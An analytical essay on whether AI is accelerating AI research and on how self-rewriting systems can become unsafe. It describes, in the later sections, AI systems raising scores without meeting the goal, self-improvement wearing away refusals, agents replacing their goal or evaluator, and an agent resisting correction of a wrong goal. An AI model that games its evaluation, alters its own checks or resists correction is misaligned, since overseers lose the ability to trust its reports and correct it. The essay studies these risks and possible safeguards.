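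METR's later assessment doesn't settle the question, because a doubled rate is compatible with every row of the table. Suppose coding agents suddenly double the effort that goes into research. Progress speeds up at once, but if $\lambda$ is smaller than $\beta$, it then slows as ideas get harder to find. To show that the acceleration sustains itself, we would need evidence that better software keeps speeding up progress even without growth in staff or computing.

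### Computing power and experiments

Research requires experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If AI researchers produce ten times as many ideas but the company can test no more than before, most of those ideas will have to wait to be tested. Better researchers could partly offset this limit by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from each one. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

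Cotra uses this limit to argue that AI must already be speeding up researchers enormously. Overall progress comes from better software and more computing. If each used to supply half of it and computing keeps growing at the old rate, software progress has to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing available for experiments hasn't sped up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas have become harder to find.

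That is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report informally, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Cotra's calculation starts from a doubling caused by AI, and METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would give a much smaller figure. People are also poor at estimating how much a tool speeds them up.

The kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes can also stall progress if AI helps with only one part of training. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a while and then depends on the part that AI can't improve. They expect the largest gains in work that is easy to check, such as making existing code faster, and smaller gains in work like designing new architectures.

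Better models bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data to relax some of these limits. But chips take time to manufacture, and Genewein and colleagues argue that physical steps like this will dampen self-improvement. They propose looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict the gains from further rounds of self-improvement, much as existing scaling laws predict the gains from larger models.

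A loop could also make algorithms, mathematics and code improve faster and faster while abilities that are harder to test improve at the old rate. This would meet the condition for acceleration in software, but not the definition of open-ended improvement, which requires new kinds of ability.

### What forecasters expect

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR published no forecast for future models. In February, several months before METR's assessment, Kwa predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

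Others expect this much sooner. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if current trends continue. He cites the doubled rate of progress, the lack of visible bottlenecks, and similar statements from the companies themselves. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

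These forecasters deserve credit for taking the trend seriously when others underestimated it. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But their short timelines depend on the acceleration compounding, and METR measured only one change of pace. Mowshowitz acknowledges that bottlenecks could still appear and that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. I think AI could plausibly automate most research work by the end of 2027, but the public evidence is too limited to expect it.

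Some companies have made self-improvement part of their business. Sakana AI, based in Tokyo, helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine and built ShinkaEvolve. Recursive Superintelligence, a newer start-up, aims to build AI that automates AI research. Their plans show that experienced researchers think the approach is promising, but are weak evidence of when it will work. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results also don't show that the same kind of search would produce better model weights.

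Sceptics doubt that the gains will spread beyond what companies can easily measure. Salvaggio's objection that progress on checkable tasks need not carry over to other abilities fits METR's results well, in which models are improving rapidly at code while their evaluation designs remain poor. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But AI research includes a lot of checkable work. Agents could speed up research considerably before judgement became the bottleneck, and judgement may improve too.

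If Marcus's case for hybrids is right, training language models faster would still leave each successor with the same weakness until somebody changed the design.

### Which forecasts depend on hybrid design

Marcus thinks progress requires hybrid design, and Goertzel's plan for OmegaClaw also depends directly on it. Search in the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on it in the weaker sense that the system improves by editing readable code.

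The forecasts from Cotra, Mowshowitz and Kwa concern how much research AI can do and how quickly models improve as a result, whether the AI is hybrid or purely neural. The agents at Anthropic write and run programs, which makes them hybrids under the broad definition. But METR did not test whether this caused the acceleration, so its findings are not evidence that adding a reasoning engine or a symbolic memory would help.

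In Cunningham and colleagues' model, hybrid design would matter only if it changed one of the quantities in the condition. Explicit checks could raise $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ by letting agents finish more research without waiting for human review.

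## How self-rewriting systems can become unsafe

In a self-rewriting system, a faulty version may write the next one and pass on its mistakes, whereas a mistake in ordinary software stays where it is until someone fixes it. If agents do more research without waiting for human review, later versions may build on a bad change before anyone has looked at it. The system can get better at earning a score that doesn't reflect what people wanted, lose safe behaviors that no test checks for, or change the goal or the evaluator. A check that catches one of these failures can miss the others.

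### A higher score without the intended result

Zhang and colleagues describe a Darwin Gödel Machine run meant to reduce hallucination, which is when a model presents made-up statements as fact. They report that the run raised its score without solving the problem.

A score can also stop reflecting its intended goal after an agent has started work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested agents that keep records of past jobs and consult them on new ones. In one simulation, a customer-service agent granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. Its behaviour on ten test requests was stable for 50 rounds, but by round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed.

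The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one, a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the 71.8% measures how easily a misleading record sways a model, not how often working agents collect such records.

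This failure can be detected when the score rises but a separate measure of the goal does not. For example, the service agent's average rating might rise from 4.2 to 4.7 while the share of refunds that follow company policy falls from 95% to 60%. The system must not use the separate measure to choose between its versions, because that measure would then become a second score to raise.

### Safe behaviour that wears away

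Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that drifts in unintended and sometimes harmful directions. They looked for it in agents that changed their own memory, workflow, tools or model weights. The table shows how two of these agents responded to requests for harmful code, before and after they improved at ordinary coding. The last column shows the effect of adding a cautionary instruction.

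| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model. Over three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, it summarised strategies that had worked, and it then received those summaries with each harmful request. The model's weights did not change. However, the comparison agent had no memory, so the drop may come from filling the prompt with coding advice, whether or not the agent had collected that advice over several rounds.

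The workflow result is more surprising because the new workflow looks harmless. It generates three answers and has the model combine them or choose among them. The model tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which is often the most harmful one when the request is harmful. If the original agent refused 36.3% of requests and its refusals were independent, it would refuse all three times in only 4.8% of cases, close to the 5.6% the researchers measured. Refusals of the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so this is only a rough explanation, but it shows how a system can become much less safe even when no single answer has become less safe. The Darwin Gödel Machine adopted a similar workflow.

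Changes to weights had a more gradual effect. In Absolute Zero, a model trains on programming tasks it sets itself. The researchers tested models trained this way every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined as training went on, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute Zero training. In another experiment, a computer-use agent that had trained itself no longer avoided phishing websites.

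To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive, and the second was similar but carried a security risk. Averaged over eight models, agents acted unsafely on the second task 65.5% of the time. In about half of these cases the tool itself was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The researchers didn't compare these agents with ones that wrote a new tool for the second task, so the test can't show that reuse caused the unsafe behavior.

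Agents were also poor at rejecting malicious tools from other people. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects, the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of those projects. Telling that model to assess safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0%.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may start out safer and lose less of that safety. The experiments still show that improving at a task can weaken safeguards that the task score doesn't measure.

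To notice erosion, developers need to run the same safety tests on every version and compare the results with those of both its parent and the first version. If a system starts out refusing 99% of harmful requests and loses one percentage point per edit, it refuses 54% after 45 edits. On a test of 500 requests, each edit leads to only five fewer refusals, which could easily be chance. The tests also have to be frequent, because the refund agent changed within ten rounds.

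### When an agent would change its own goal

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent would rewrite its utility function, which defines its goal. In the paper's example, a chess agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, which rewards winning, with one that always returns the maximum value of 1.

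Suppose the agent will win 60 of its remaining 100 games if it keeps its goal, but only five if it switches to a goal that rates all moves equally. Everitt and colleagues show that whether it switches depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Type of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: judges the future by the goal it will have then | 60 | 100 | Change |
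| Ignorant: assumes the change won't affect its later moves | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic: foresees the effect and judges it by its present goal | 60 | 5 | Keep |

In slightly simplified form, the hedonistic and realistic agents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_k)\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\right]$$

respectively. Here $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight (the example leaves it out). The hedonistic agent scores each step with $u_{k+1}$, the utility function it will have by then, while the realistic agent always uses its present one, $u_t$.

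*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will keep its utility function. Everitt and colleagues later dropped that condition and proved that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself.

This result still leaves safety risks. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, a realistic agent has a reason to resist correction. If they built it to refine its goal as it learns, it has a reason to stop learning. The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function, not to the program that reports the results, so a chess agent whose goal is high reported rewards could keep that goal and alter the chess program to report a win every time.

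Current coding agents don't calculate expected utility this way, so the theorem doesn't predict their behavior. But the loop around them could behave like the hedonistic agent even if no agent in it wants anything. Suppose each version could supply its own evaluator, and the system kept the version that scored highest on its own evaluator. The system would then keep a version whose evaluator passed everything, even if a bug had produced that evaluator.

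One sign of this failure is a change to the evaluator's code or to the text that states the goal, which an automatic file comparison can detect. Another is that the old and new evaluators rank the same versions differently. If the new evaluator scores version 30 higher than version 20, and a protected copy of the old one scores it lower, the meaning of "better" has changed. The new standard may be an improvement, but people need to check whether it is.

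### Edits that make a system harder to correct

A system can lose the ability to learn reliably from evidence even if its goal and evaluator stay the same. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call the cause the utility-learning tension. An edit can raise the system's score on the data it has while making that score a worse predictor of its performance on new data.

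One example is a learner that sorts numbers into two classes using the sign of a polynomial. Suppose it trains on ten labeled numbers and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its fit. By degree 9 it can fit any labels for those numbers, even ones chosen by coin flips. Each edit improved the fit, but a perfect fit is now no evidence that the learner will classify an eleventh number correctly.

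Standard learning theory guarantees that, with enough data, a learner will do nearly as well as the best model in its family, whatever distribution the data come from. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps this guarantee if and only if the combined capacity of all the models it could reach stays below some limit. Capacity is roughly the largest number of examples that a family of models can fit, however those examples are labelled. Changing the training method does not break the guarantee if the family of models stays the same.

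One proposal is to accept an edit only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the system's capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. The cap catches problems that the validation test can miss. It also means that the system can safely become more complex only as it collects more data.

The theorem assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, and its guarantee holds even in the worst case. Large neural networks can memorise random labels yet often generalise well, so a system that loses the guarantee may still learn.

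*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this argument to safety training, which is also learning from a limited number of examples. If engineers correct 50 unsafe actions, a system with too much capacity might memorise those 50 and behave as before everywhere else. The argument is theoretical, but engineers can test for this memorisation by checking whether a correction carries over to cases they held back from training.

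### Does readable code make a hybrid safer?

Supporters of hybrid systems argue that people can inspect a program, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights. This does make hybrid systems easier to audit and roll back. When the refund agent's behaviour collapsed, Shao and colleagues used its logs to trace the cause to a single refund. A developer could delete that record and keep the rest of the memory. Developers can undo a faulty training step by restoring the old weights, but they then lose everything else the model learned in that step.

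However, the workflow experiment shows that reviewers may learn little from reading the code. They would see instructions to generate three answers and combine them, which is ordinary engineering. The danger came from the neural model's bias toward certain answers, which was in its weights. In most hybrids the language model also writes the code and interprets its results, so weights that nobody can read influence almost everything the system does.

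Code can also grow faster than people can review it. At 300 lines an hour, one reviewer needs more than four working days to read 10,000 lines, which an agent can write in far less time. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to understand. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic raises a similar concern about its own organisation in a company filing, warning that it may lose sight of some processes as Claude speeds up its work, making them hard for anyone to understand or control.

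A hybrid is therefore easier to audit than a purely neural system if its symbolic part is small and stable and produces the behaviour being audited. A 200-line control loop can meet those conditions, but a codebase that an agent has rewritten 80 times may not.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people review a short statement of what the code must never do, and that a machine check the code itself. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of complete safety.

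Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The world model describes rainfall, inflow and how quickly water leaves through each gate. The specification requires the water to stay below ten metres with a probability of at least 99.99% over a year. The AI can rewrite its controller any number of times, but the verifier blocks any new version without a valid proof that it meets the specification. Nobody has to understand how the controller works. The proof is also easier than in a Gödel machine, because it only has to show that the new version is safe enough, not that it is the best available change.

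The main objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the world model and the specification. If the model omits landslides, and debris from one blocks a gate, the dam can overflow even though every step of the proof is correct. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model and measure the physical world in enough detail to support strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. Human aims are at least as hard to specify as the physical world is to model. A limit of ten metres of water is precise, but there is no agreed formal definition of manipulating a voter or harming a community.

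Defenders can reasonably reply that a world model doesn't have to cover everything when the system controls a dam, or perhaps a power grid. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft using simplified models with safety margins, and a monitor can switch to a simple backup controller when observations contradict the model. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose agent that talks to people and writes arbitrary software, because its designers can't list in advance the situations it will meet.

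The most promising use of proof for self-rewriting systems is the still narrower task of showing that no version can write outside its own folder, reach the network or alter the evaluator. This requires a model of a computer, which engineers can specify far better than a model of society. The proof would hold only if the hardware and surrounding software behaved as modelled.

### The safeguards in current experiments

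Zhang and colleagues used simpler protections for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also kept its agents out of real development environments and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

| Safeguard | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeps a bad action away from other computers | A fault that people later carry out with the finished agent |
| Time limits | Stop runaway programs and limit costs | Harm that takes seconds, or erosion over many short runs |
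| Version history | Shows where a fault entered and restores an earlier version | Faults nobody notices, and effects outside the system |
| Human review | Catches suspicious changes that no test covers | Faults in the weights, or in more code than people can read |
| Uneditable evaluator | Keeps the standard the same for every version | Anything the evaluator fails to measure |

These protections are sensible for research on coding benchmarks. Isolation is the most important because it limits the damage when the others fail, but it depends on people setting it up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests that were meant to be offline but had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Isolation also ends when people put the agent to work, since a useful coding agent needs access to real code.

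An evaluator that the system cannot edit limits improvement to what the evaluator can detect, but letting the system rewrite it gives people less assurance, because passing no longer means the same thing each time.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine compromises by testing each new evaluator against fixed human judgements, so it provides assurance only about what those judgements cover. Another compromise would let the system change how it measures ability while people keep a separate set of safety tests that it can't edit. Those tests would need additions as the system gained new abilities, because a test of whether it refuses to write harmful code doesn't show how it behaves once it can run a business. People would have to write or check the additions, and how fast they could do this would limit how fast the system could safely gain new abilities.

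### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale because their models help build the next ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several of the same safeguards for Claude's work inside the company, including isolation and reviews of code changes, as well as automated monitoring.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. Both can be true because the threshold concerns the pace of progress and is meant to give notice before the danger becomes high. Zinner explains that the threshold is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate, and AI is plausibly responsible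 for a substantial part of the increase.

The public version of the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July. Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

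The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so we can't tell from these figures whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But they do show that the public report was more reassuring than the private evidence justified. A warning threshold is of little use if the public learns how close a company is to it only after an outside evaluator has read the private version.

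METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous edition, from February, finding that its evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Part of that evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence showed that the model couldn't automate research in key areas.

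These reviews are valuable but not fully independent. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review of the automated research section. A separate review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covers the section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend). The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions to this review, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change while the company was checking it.

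On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In an assessment dated the day before, it had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast makes sense because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had recognized a past acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't evaluate the forecast, because the company hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

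Anthropic's policy for this stage includes recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. This would help when there is too much material for people to read. However, related models may make similar mistakes, so people would still need to test the monitors with planted faults.
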